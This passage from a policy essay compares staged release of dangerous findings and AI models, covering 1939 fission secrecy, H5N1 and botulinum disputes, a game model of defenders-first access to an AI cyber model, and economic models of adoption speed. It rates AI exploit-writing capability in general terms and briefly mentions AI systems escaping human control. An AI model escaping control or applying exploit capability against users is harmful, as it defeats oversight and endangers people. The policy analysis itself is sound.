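The board called for a secure system for sharing sensitive findings, and acknowledged that this raised complex questions, many of them legal. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries had a legitimate need to know, and find a lawful way to send them the details. Nobody had settled these questions before the papers were finished, and the journals were waiting. The board had asked the government to build the system "expeditiously", but eighteen months later the California team published its botulinum papers without one.

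The dispute delayed publication by several months. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government had used its export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised version for full publication. In the United States, export law was instead an obstacle to partial secrecy.

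The year-long research pause was probably the larger drawback. It gave governments time to write rules, and in March 2012 the US government issued a policy for identifying such research early, before there is a manuscript to dispute. The attempt at secrecy may also have done harm. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public fight over whether to release something draws it to the attention of people who might misuse it. By then it was too late to keep the result secret, because Fouchier had announced it at a conference in September 2011.

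### The physicists' silence on fission

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that this could lead to a bomb and that Germany might build it first. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to delay printing results that bore on a chain reaction. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. The delay would last until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Nobody foresaw a defence against an atomic bomb, so this condition had little to do with a countermeasure.

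Leading British and American physicists agreed, some of them reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and published in April. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They feared losing credit and funding to those who broke it. An inaccurate American press report had also convinced them that the main facts were already public. Their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium.

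Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, succeeded a year later, as German troops were defeating France. He persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones from publication and circulated them to a limited number of physicists. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was entirely voluntary.

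Within weeks, Breit had set up the kind of restricted circulation that the NSABB could not find in 2012. His task was easier because he needed only one country's journals to agree, in wartime, and many of the physicists involved knew one another. He also promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, which partly addressed the worry about credit that had influenced the French. Until then the authors went without recognition, which Szilard had suggested offsetting with extra pay for young physicists.

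The silence may have done a lot to hinder German reactor work. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement that mattered for building a reactor. German scientists later got the same quantity wrong and relied on a much scarcer material, which they never obtained in sufficient amounts. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. No one can test that, but the episode is better evidence that withholding hindered a real adversary than either of the biology cases.

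Withholding papers also gave information away. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals contained nothing about fission. He had concluded, correctly, that scientists there were working on it in secret, and he urged Stalin to act. Stalin decided to start a project later that year. Igor Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, thought that the letter may have played some role but that the cause of the decision was still unclear (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). Soviet intelligence was also reporting on Western work, so the letter was probably not decisive.

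Flerov could interpret the silence because he knew the subject and had seen papers on it appear regularly until then. He could infer that fission was important, but not what the results were. Had the physicists kept quiet from the beginning, as Szilard wanted, he would have had less of a change to notice. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, which could have disguised the gap, but evidently too few to mislead a specialist.

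Raising an alarm publicly can reveal the same thing. Lewis and colleagues write that Japan took the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Arnon's team ran this risk by announcing the danger and withholding only the details, as did the NSABB when it initially recommended the same approach for the bird flu papers. Complete silence would have avoided the risk but left health authorities without a warning.

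## Why might giving defenders a capability first reduce harm?

Defenders-first release gives a dangerous capability first to the people who can build a countermeasure. Arnon's team did the opposite when it kept its botulinum strain from the laboratories that could have tested a treatment. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* applies defenders-first release to software. The company expects capabilities like those of Claude Mythos to be widely accessible "within months".

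The argument for giving defenders a capability first is that they have more work to do. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to get a tested patch onto users' machines. If both sides complete each step equally quickly, the attacker finishes first because it has fewer steps. Giving everyone a better model doesn't change that, and it does little to speed up installing the patch, since a hospital's willingness to restart its machines doesn't depend on how fast a model writes code. But if only the defender has the better model for a while, the defender may finish first.

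Attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch was released. The average for 2024 was one day before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could greatly lengthen these averages.

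It is less clear that AI makes the imbalance worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. It does give one reason to expect defenders to be slower, which is that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools. This matters to defenders such as power companies but not to criminals. CyberScoop adds that companies and governments need consensus, several layers of approval and legal review before they hand security work to automated tools.

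### A game with three players

Landolt and colleagues modeled the defenders-first argument as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer chooses a window *W*, the number of weekly rounds when only the defender has the new model. If *W* is zero, both sides get it at the same time. Under full withholding, both keep the previous model for all 48 rounds of the game. The developer commits to its choice before the other two start to compete, making this a Stackelberg game.

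The defender and the attacker compete over up to three flaws, and each takes one action a week. An action's chance of success, which Landolt and colleagues call a capability rate, depends on the player's model. A player who fails can try again the next week. Shipping a tested patch takes a week and always succeeds. The share of machines with the patch then grows by about 11 percentage points a week, so full installation takes nine weeks.

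An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week. A strike does one unit of damage if no machine has the patch, and proportionally less as more machines get it. The attacker tries to maximise the damage and the defender tries to minimise it.

The developer's payoff is

*U(W) = u(W) − c × W*

where *u(W)* is the defender's welfare and *c* is the cost to the developer of a week's delay. Welfare is a negative number, made up of the expected damage and a small charge for each action the defender takes. Full withholding counts as 48 weeks of delay. For each *W*, Landolt and colleagues worked backwards from the last week to find out how the two sides would play, and then picked the *W* with the highest payoff. Arora, Telang and Xu had a coordinator time the publication of one flaw, whereas this developer times the attacker's access to a tool that can find many.

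### Working through one release

For the release that Anthropic faced in April 2026, the new model is Mythos Preview and the previous one is Claude Opus 4.6. The game uses these weekly chances of success:

| Action | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
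| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An action that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to have a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks to find the flaw, write the patch and test it, plus one week to ship it, for a total of about 10.2 weeks. The attacker therefore has a working exploit about three weeks before the patch ships and about twelve weeks before it reaches the last machine.

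Now suppose the attacker still has Opus 4.6. The attacker then needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks, so the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

That lead is small compared with the nine weeks that installation takes, so only about 17% of machines have the patch when the exploit is ready. Even so, if every step took exactly its average time, the attacker would do 7.6 units of damage when both sides have the new model and 3.1 when only the defender has it. A head start can also reduce harm when it doesn't put the defender ahead, because each week it delays the exploit is a week without attacks.

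The head start remains useful after the patch ships, because attackers can work out an exploit from the patch. An attacker using Mythos Preview takes an average of 3.4 weeks to do this, when about 62% of machines are still unpatched, while one using Opus 4.6 takes 5.9 weeks, when about 35% are. A developer that released the model to everyone on the day the patches came out would lose this part of the benefit.

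Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps. The same sums for their five models suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| Model that both sides have | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks | Defender, by 4.6 weeks |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks | Defender, by 1.6 weeks |
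| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks | Attacker, by 0.8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |

The defender has the same number of steps in every row but comes first only with the two oldest models. The order changes because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises faster than the other estimated chances. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it rises 86%, compared with 29% for writing a patch. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The case for giving defenders a head start is therefore stronger for a model like Mythos Preview than for one that mostly improves repair.

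### The best window

A defender with GPT-4o is first on average, but with bad luck it sometimes fails for months while the attacker attacks every week. The full game includes this luck, which the average leaves out. When both sides use the same model, the defender's welfare over the full game is about as bad with GPT-4o (−13.8) as with Mythos Preview (−13.2), while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which everyone has to run faster to stay in the same place.

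With two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give defenders a head start of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27, the level in the GPT-4o game. The defender's welfare rises by 3.48 units, and the developer loses 1.2 from the delay. Full withholding does worse because the defender, too, has only the old model.

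The improvement in welfare is about a quarter, much smaller than a simple calculation would give. This is because the attacker sometimes succeeds with the old model by luck, and when there are two flaws, it can work on one while the defender patches the other.

The length of the window is the least reliable of these results. The best window for the same release is 12 weeks when the game includes one flaw and 24 when it includes two. Landolt and colleagues stopped at three flaws because the calculation grows too quickly, but a real release involves thousands of flaws and many teams working on them at once. They say the game identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

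They also tested whether the choice depends on the exact rates. For each step from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of rates at random from around their estimates and solved the one-flaw game again. Giving defenders the model first was best in 80% of draws for the small improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. In the Mythos Preview draws, an average of 23% of attacks were averted.

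### Where the estimates come from

No one has measured the weekly rates. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all simulated by the language model GPT-5.1. The panel estimated each rate from benchmark results and the developers' own reports on their models. The random draws reflect how far the five disagreed. But five personas of one model probably share its mistakes, and the draws can't reveal an error that all five make. The 80 to 95% therefore shows that the result holds despite disagreement within the panel, but it isn't the probability that defenders-first release is the right policy.

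The rates also fit poorly with other evidence on timing. Landolt and colleagues write that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours, yet their panel's rate for Mythos Preview implies more than three weeks. Part of the gap may be because the first figure describes an easy flaw and the second a typical one. Fortunately, this rate affects the outcome least of the five, while the rates for writing and testing patches affect it most.

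Later measurements put those same two rates in doubt. The panel considered patches easier than exploits for every model to write. Heldt, Turk and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the game, tested this directly in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026). They gave AI systems paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it, in five software environments whose solutions had never been public. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. Of 209 flaws that were already public, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, repaired slightly more than it exploited, though the difference could be due to chance.

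Many repairs also left the software exploitable. In 92 of 524 test periods in which the original exploit no longer worked, another exploit did. Heldt and colleagues caution that these periods are not independent and include unfinished work, so the result does not measure how often patches that vendors ship fail. They chose software they knew well, did not test Mythos Preview, and scored the two kinds of task by different criteria. Still, the game's assumption that a tested patch permanently removes the flaw looks optimistic.

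If writing a patch that holds takes twice as many attempts as the panel thought, the defender ships after about 13.4 weeks and no longer beats even an attacker with the older model. The head start is still worth having, because an attacker with Mythos Preview would be ready even sooner, after seven weeks.

The game may also underestimate how long installation takes. Landolt and colleagues assumed that every machine has the patch after nine weeks, based on an industry report in which software companies took 63 days on average to fix a flaw. If 63 days is the average, many organisations take longer. Operators of industrial equipment can be far slower. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites a survey of 150 respondents in which only 15% of organisations installed patches at least monthly. Almost half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise,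 and a similar share feared interrupting operations. A head start for the companies that write patches gives these operators more time but doesn't fix their staff shortages.

### What waiting costs, and whom the defender stands for

The developer's loss from delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 a week, which makes twenty weeks of delay as bad for the developer as one strike on a completely unpatched flaw. They picked this value from the range in which an intermediate window is best, so that result is unsurprising. A higher value shortens the window. For the Mythos Preview release, though, some head start remained the best choice at every value they tried.

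The calculation also assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a software vendor bears only part of its users' losses, and the same may be true of an AI company. If the company counted a quarter of the defender's losses, it would gain 0.87 units from the 24-week window and lose 1.2, so it would do better to release at once or choose a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may prefer a shorter window than is best for society.

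The argument also simplifies by assuming a single defender, who gets the model. In practice, a developer gives some defenders access and leaves out others, who face the same attackers with older tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this problem for whole countries, whose defenders can lose access because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. Defenders without access still benefit when a company that has it patches software they use, but this does not help with programs they wrote themselves or that no such company maintains.

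Letting in more defenders would reduce this problem but give more people the chance to misuse the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for a middle course, in which a developer verifies many defensive users and monitors what they do. It also warns that a small closed group can build up a private backlog of unfixed flaws. Those flaws remain exploitable, and anyone who steals the list would know what to attack.

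The backlog suggests a limit on how much a better model can help defenders. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, patching improves enough, but the number of attackers grows faster than defenders' ability to find flaws. Patching can also be the bottleneck, so a head start with a tool that mostly finds flaws will be partly wasted if the people who fix them are already busy.

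### How a leak or a rival shortens the window

In the game, the attacker gets the new model exactly when the developer decides. A real attacker might steal it, use a careless partner's login, or wait for another company to release an equally capable model. The protection then ends on the developer's release date or when one of these events happens, whichever comes first.

If the attacker gets Mythos Preview after four weeks and its work advances steadily, it will have done about a third of it with Opus 4.6 by then. It finishes the rest faster with Mythos Preview, for a total of 8.7 weeks. The patch takes 10.2 weeks, so the attacker is first again. Under these assumptions, the defender has to keep its advantage for about eight weeks for the patch to come out first.

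A developer can't know in advance when the defenders' advantage will end. If there were a 5% chance each week of a leak or a comparable release, a planned window of 24 weeks would last about 14 on average. Leaks alone would create roughly that weekly risk if fifty partners each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of the model in any week. These probabilities are invented, but they show how adding partners shortens the expected window even when all of them are honest.

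Leaks also differ from rival releases in that defenders may not know about them. When a competitor releases a similar model, everyone can see it, so the first developer has little reason to keep waiting. Defenders outside the original circle also get a better tool that day. After a secret theft, the developer may keep the model from everyone else for months, believing that attackers don't have it. The excluded defenders are then worse off than they would have been under immediate release.

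Attackers' tools are also likely to improve gradually during the window, rather than all at once at the end. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a US government test of exploit writing on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 21.4. GPT-5.5's public version has safeguards against the riskier cyber requests, so an attacker couldn't use all of its ability. But a defender's advantage over an attacker using GPT-5.5 is still smaller than the gap between two of Anthropic's own models suggests, and it shrinks with each new public release.

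Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. Their best window, 168 days, is about as long as Chinese models have lagged behind American ones on cyber tasks (four to seven months), so a developer that waited much longer might not protect anyone.

A head start that ends early still delays some attacks. Because it may end early, defenders have reason to fix the most dangerous flaws first. That possibility also weakens the case for long windows, because every week of delay hurts the developer and the later weeks are the least likely to protect anyone.

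### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

A head start helps defenders who can act on it. Developers can patch a software flaw, but it is harder to fix what lets someone use an AI model to imitate a voice, run a fraud or argue for a political cause. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules from software security. They were writing during the dispute over GPT-2, when OpenAI and its critics both used the language of vulnerability disclosure.

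Publishing research that people could misuse can help either attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most can use a result but could not have produced it. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new and brings more people to work on a solution, provided that a solution exists and is cheap enough to spread.

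Software flaws meet nearly all of these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it tells them less. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

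Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the locks, because AI imitates things people do, so misusing it exploits the ways people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update. Teaching everyone to distrust what they hear would also do some harm, since people would start to doubt genuine calls.

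If the defender in Landolt and colleagues' game had no patch to write, the attacker would eventually be ready and the damage would never decline. Keeping the model from the attacker would postpone the harm, and giving it to the defender would not help. The argument for releasing to defenders first would then become an argument for withholding the capability from everyone, or releasing it only with safeguards that hold.

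A solution doesn't have to be technical, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that in many cases some technical, institutional or behavioural measure will work. For example, a company can require employees to call back on a known number before they transfer money, however convincing the voice on the first call was. Early access to a voice-copying model could help a bank find out which of its checks no longer work.

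Another reply is that a few large organisations sometimes control the place where the misuse happens. A social network can change its rules for every account at once, which is easier than persuading millions of people to update their computers. Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse, but they conclude that such a company would probably have made the discovery itself and so would learn little from its publication. This objection is weaker against early access than against publication, because even an expert company may not have a comparable model to test its defences against.

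Developers could also give early access to people who build detectors for AI-generated material. This helps, but attackers can use a detector to select the output that gets past it. In 2019, researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news for others to study. They found that articles that had passed its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Even a detector that works may be impractical to use. To catch a faked voice, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would flag some innocent ones.

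The contrast with software is also less sharp than it was in 2020. Hospitals had not installed a working patch before WannaCry, and AI-written repairs can fail against a second exploit. Some of the worst break-ins involve no software flaw. In the attacks it investigated in 2025, Mandiant found that deceiving people by voice was the second most common way in, after software exploits, though it doesn't say how many of the callers used AI. People have known about this kind of fraud for decades, which suggests that awareness alone does not remove the weakness, although firm procedures might.

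These replies are more convincing for fraud than for persuasion. Fraud usually ends with someone sending a payment or revealing a password, and an organisation can require a check before either step. A machine-written political argument may contain nothing false, and it can work without anyone's approval. It relies on people's willingness to change their minds when they hear a good argument, which few would want to fix. A developer could give election officials or newspapers a model that writes such arguments six months early, but it would be hard to say what they should finish in that time.

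## Does slower release help society adapt, or only postpone the shock?

Governments and companies can prepare for machine-written propaganda, even though an election authority can't remove voters' openness to persuasion. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments could make election interference a crime and social networks could ask for evidence that a person runs each account. In extreme cases, they suggest, a country could hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

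Bernardi and colleagues call such measures societal adaptation, meaning changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing whether it exists or how far it has spread. The wider argument for slow release is that institutions need time to make these changes. In that argument, the recipient who must be ready is the public, most of whom will never apply for early access.

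### Preparing for a capability that will spread

Society can intervene at three points between the use of an AI system and the final damage. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping someone will reveal a password. The company can make this harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details. It can make the attempt more likely to fail by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft by keeping some false documents on its servers. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy, and all three work whichever model the criminal uses.

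The case for relying on such measures is that developers cannot keep a capability scarce for long. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes keeping track of the most advanced AI systems from controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The most advanced systems need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find. A fixed ability gets cheaper to build every year, so a government trying to contain it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb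 kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and inspectors had to watch every landowner.

Toner therefore rejects permanent restriction and wants institutions to make the most of the adaptation buffer. She says the buffer begins when people can clearly see a capability coming, before it first appears. She wrote that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

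The buffer is longer if developers delay wide availability or researchers forecast dangerous capabilities sooner. A staged release can help with both if the developer says publicly what it is holding back and why.

Institutions then have to use the time. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and checks whether it worked. The last step can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after it was widely understood to be harmful. Those who need to act may not know about the risk, or may lack money and staff. Some responses also require several countries to cooperate. Delaying a model's release doesn't remove these obstacles, but it gives people more time to work on them.

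### What people can learn from an early release

OpenAI has argued that institutions also need experience of the technology. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it wanted to release increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. People could then find out what the systems do, and regulators could write rules, while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it was hard to plan without trying things because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It hoped to avoid situations in which society had only "one shot to get it right".

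Here the early steps are valuable for what they reveal, rather than for the repairs defenders can make, as in the defenders-first argument. The claim is most plausible for harms that depend on how people respond. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of AI in schools, which may at first make students harder to assess and less motivated, and later give them new, personal ways to learn. A short trial would show only the first effect. Conversely, a new social media algorithm could look harmless to a tester until millions of people use it.

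The claim is weaker for the capabilities that developers have been most reluctant to release. A laboratory can test whether a model writes working exploits without giving it to attackers. It can't learn how many criminals would use the model, but neither can a developer that releases it only to vetted partners, because that release excludes criminals.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from products in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument is convenient for a company that sells access, though it may still be right. OpenAI did say in 2023 that the balance between benefits and dangers could change, and that it would then significantly alter its plans for continuous release.

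### Two economic models, and the assumption that divides them

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date, and some of the sectors already using the technology can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A planner who cares about everybody decides when each sector should switch.

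In their illustration, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The planner's estimate of the chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

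In this model, the planner first adopts the technology in the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year and the old one's by 2%, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new technology's productivity grows by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60. The planner waits longer with a faster-growing technology because the possible damage grows with it. The benefits in the distant future are also so large that a few years' delay loses little by comparison.

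These long waits depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain nothing. If it started out more than 25% better and the other numbers stayed the same, the least risky sectors would adopt it immediately.

Acemoglu and Lensman's more important assumption is that the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society would learn just as much by leaving it unused for 20 years as by using it. They make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave learning from early use to future work.

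Gans instead assumes that harms are discovered through use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. He compares this with what he calls lab learning, his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, in which tests may reveal the harm while nobody uses the technology.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology brings $10 billion of benefits a year if everyone uses it, with a 10% chance that it also does $110 billion of harm a year. The planner has two years to consider and values them equally. On average the technology loses $1 billion a year, so a planner who could learn nothing would never use it. One who can learn should do the following:

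| How the planner discovers harm | If use can be reversed | If use can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Everyone uses it at once: gain of $8 billion | 45% use it in the first year: gain of $1 billion |
| Through a test that finds half of all harms | Wait a year: gain of $4 billion | Wait a year: gain of $4 billion |
| Through a test that finds every harm | Wait a year: gain of $9 billion | Wait a year: gain of $9 billion |

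If use is reversible and is the only way to learn whether the technology is harmful, using the technology everywhere loses $1 billion on average in the first year. But the planner then knows for certain whether it is harmful, and has a 90% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second year. If the planner can't reverse the decision, using the technology everywhere is a bad bet, because any harm would continue in the second year. A limited trial that expands if nothing goes wrong is better.

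The two papers differ mainly over whether society can learn without using the technology. Both treat irreversibility as a reason for caution. In the example, waiting is better than a reversible trial only if a test finds at least 90% of harms, but it is better than an irreversible trial if the test finds at least about 20%.

Staging is the best plan in only one part of the table, where people learn through use and can't undo it. Even there, the 45% depends on Gans's assumption that a trial reveals harm in proportion to its size. If a small, closely watched trial reveals more harm than its size would predict, the first step can be smaller.

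A hosted model belongs mostly in the left-hand column because the developer can withdraw it, while open weights belong in the right-hand column. The economics therefore supports trying hosted models fairly early but requiring much more testing before anyone publishes weights.

### A limit on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that society can learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. They also assume that the regulator has two disadvantages. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

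They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how widely or intensively the company may use the technology at each date, which the regulator revises as it learns more. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company privately knows and whichever of these preferences it has. The speed limit is also the only rule of this kind that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Roughly, a company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and this caution benefits society too.

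In an extension, people can also use the time to reduce the danger, for instance by developing vaccines or safety techniques, though this gets harder as use grows. Waiting is then worthwhile for both what people learn and what they build, and the same kind of cap is still best.

The proof concerns a single company and a regulator who can enforce the cap. It doesn't help much when a rival in another country can release a similar model. That problem is even worse for Acemoglu and Lensman's 40-year path, which no developer could follow alone.

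### One large step or several small ones

One objection to slow release is that it would make the eventual shock larger. Developers keep improving their models while the public waits, so when the developer or a rival releases one, people face several years' progress in one step.

*Sovereign by necessity?* cites a test that shows how large such a step could be. In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on a simulated attack on a company's network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on it, but by early 2026 the best one completed more than half. A security manager who had seen each new model would have noticed the trend well before the end, while one who had seen only the first and the last would have had very little warning.

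OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one because of a similar worry. But the company also said that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments so that society had enough time to adapt. The two positions are compatible, since slower development with regular releases gives people more time without building up unreleased capability.

Defenders of staged release can reply that a delay doesn't have to make the steps larger. Suppose the best models improve by one step every four months. If a developer releases each model eight months late, the public still sees one step every four months. Three steps arrive together only if the developer releases nothing for a year and then publishes its latest model. A developer can also publish test results and demonstrations during the delay so institutions know what to expect.

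The reply has limits. A developer that is always eight months ahead of the public has an advantage over everyone else, and a theft of its newest model could deliver two steps in capability at once. People may also ignore a written warning about a system they have never used. Still, the objection is much stronger against withholding a model silently than against releasing models steadily and reporting openly on what is coming.

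The economic models can't settle this dispute, because none of them includes any harm from sudden change. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves whether or not anyone uses it. A sector that switches in year 40 gets 40 years of improvement at once and suffers no extra disruption. Likewise, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company that has stayed below the cap may jump to it. If institutions need time to adjust to each step, all three models leave out one of the main reasons for going gradually.

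### How many months there are, and what fits into them

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, that implies a buffer of roughly 8 to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, which suggests a shorter buffer. The institute's range is probably safer to plan around, because the institute measured an existing gap, while Anthropic was making a forecast and has a stake in how people see its lead.

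The gap between open and closed models may also be shrinking. *Sovereign by necessity?*, which discusses official tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, describes the gap on cyber tasks as "real but narrowing".

The length of the buffer also depends on the attacker. It ends first against attackers who can use a less careful company's model, and later against those who need a model they can run at home. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class computing cluster to become possible on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. The buffer could also end without any new release, if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

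Some useful measures can probably be completed in four to fourteen months. A bank can introduce a rule about calling customers back, and a city can rehearse restarting its power grid. A government can warn the operators of critical infrastructure and buy protective equipment for a possible epidemic. These measures require money and a decision, but no new inventions.

Other measures are unlikely to be finished before wider release. Toner's list for biology includes a universal flu vaccine and a large expansion of disease monitoring. Hospitals can't quickly replace every machine that runs on obsolete software. Even simple administrative work can be slow. The system for sharing sensitive findings that the US biosecurity board requested in 2012 still didn't exist eighteen months later. There are also many recipients to reach. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers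 and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but its own programme had only about 200 partners even after it expanded.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience adapting to machines more capable than itself.

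For projects that take years, an earlier start helps more than a slightly later release. If a developer holds a model back for three months, a vaccine programme gains three months, but it could gain a year or more from a good forecast. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H acted on such a forecast. They expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread, so they were already funding work to protect infrastructure in 2024, Bernardi and colleagues report.

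## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps, partly to give the public time to adapt. GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, in roughly the same style. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to.

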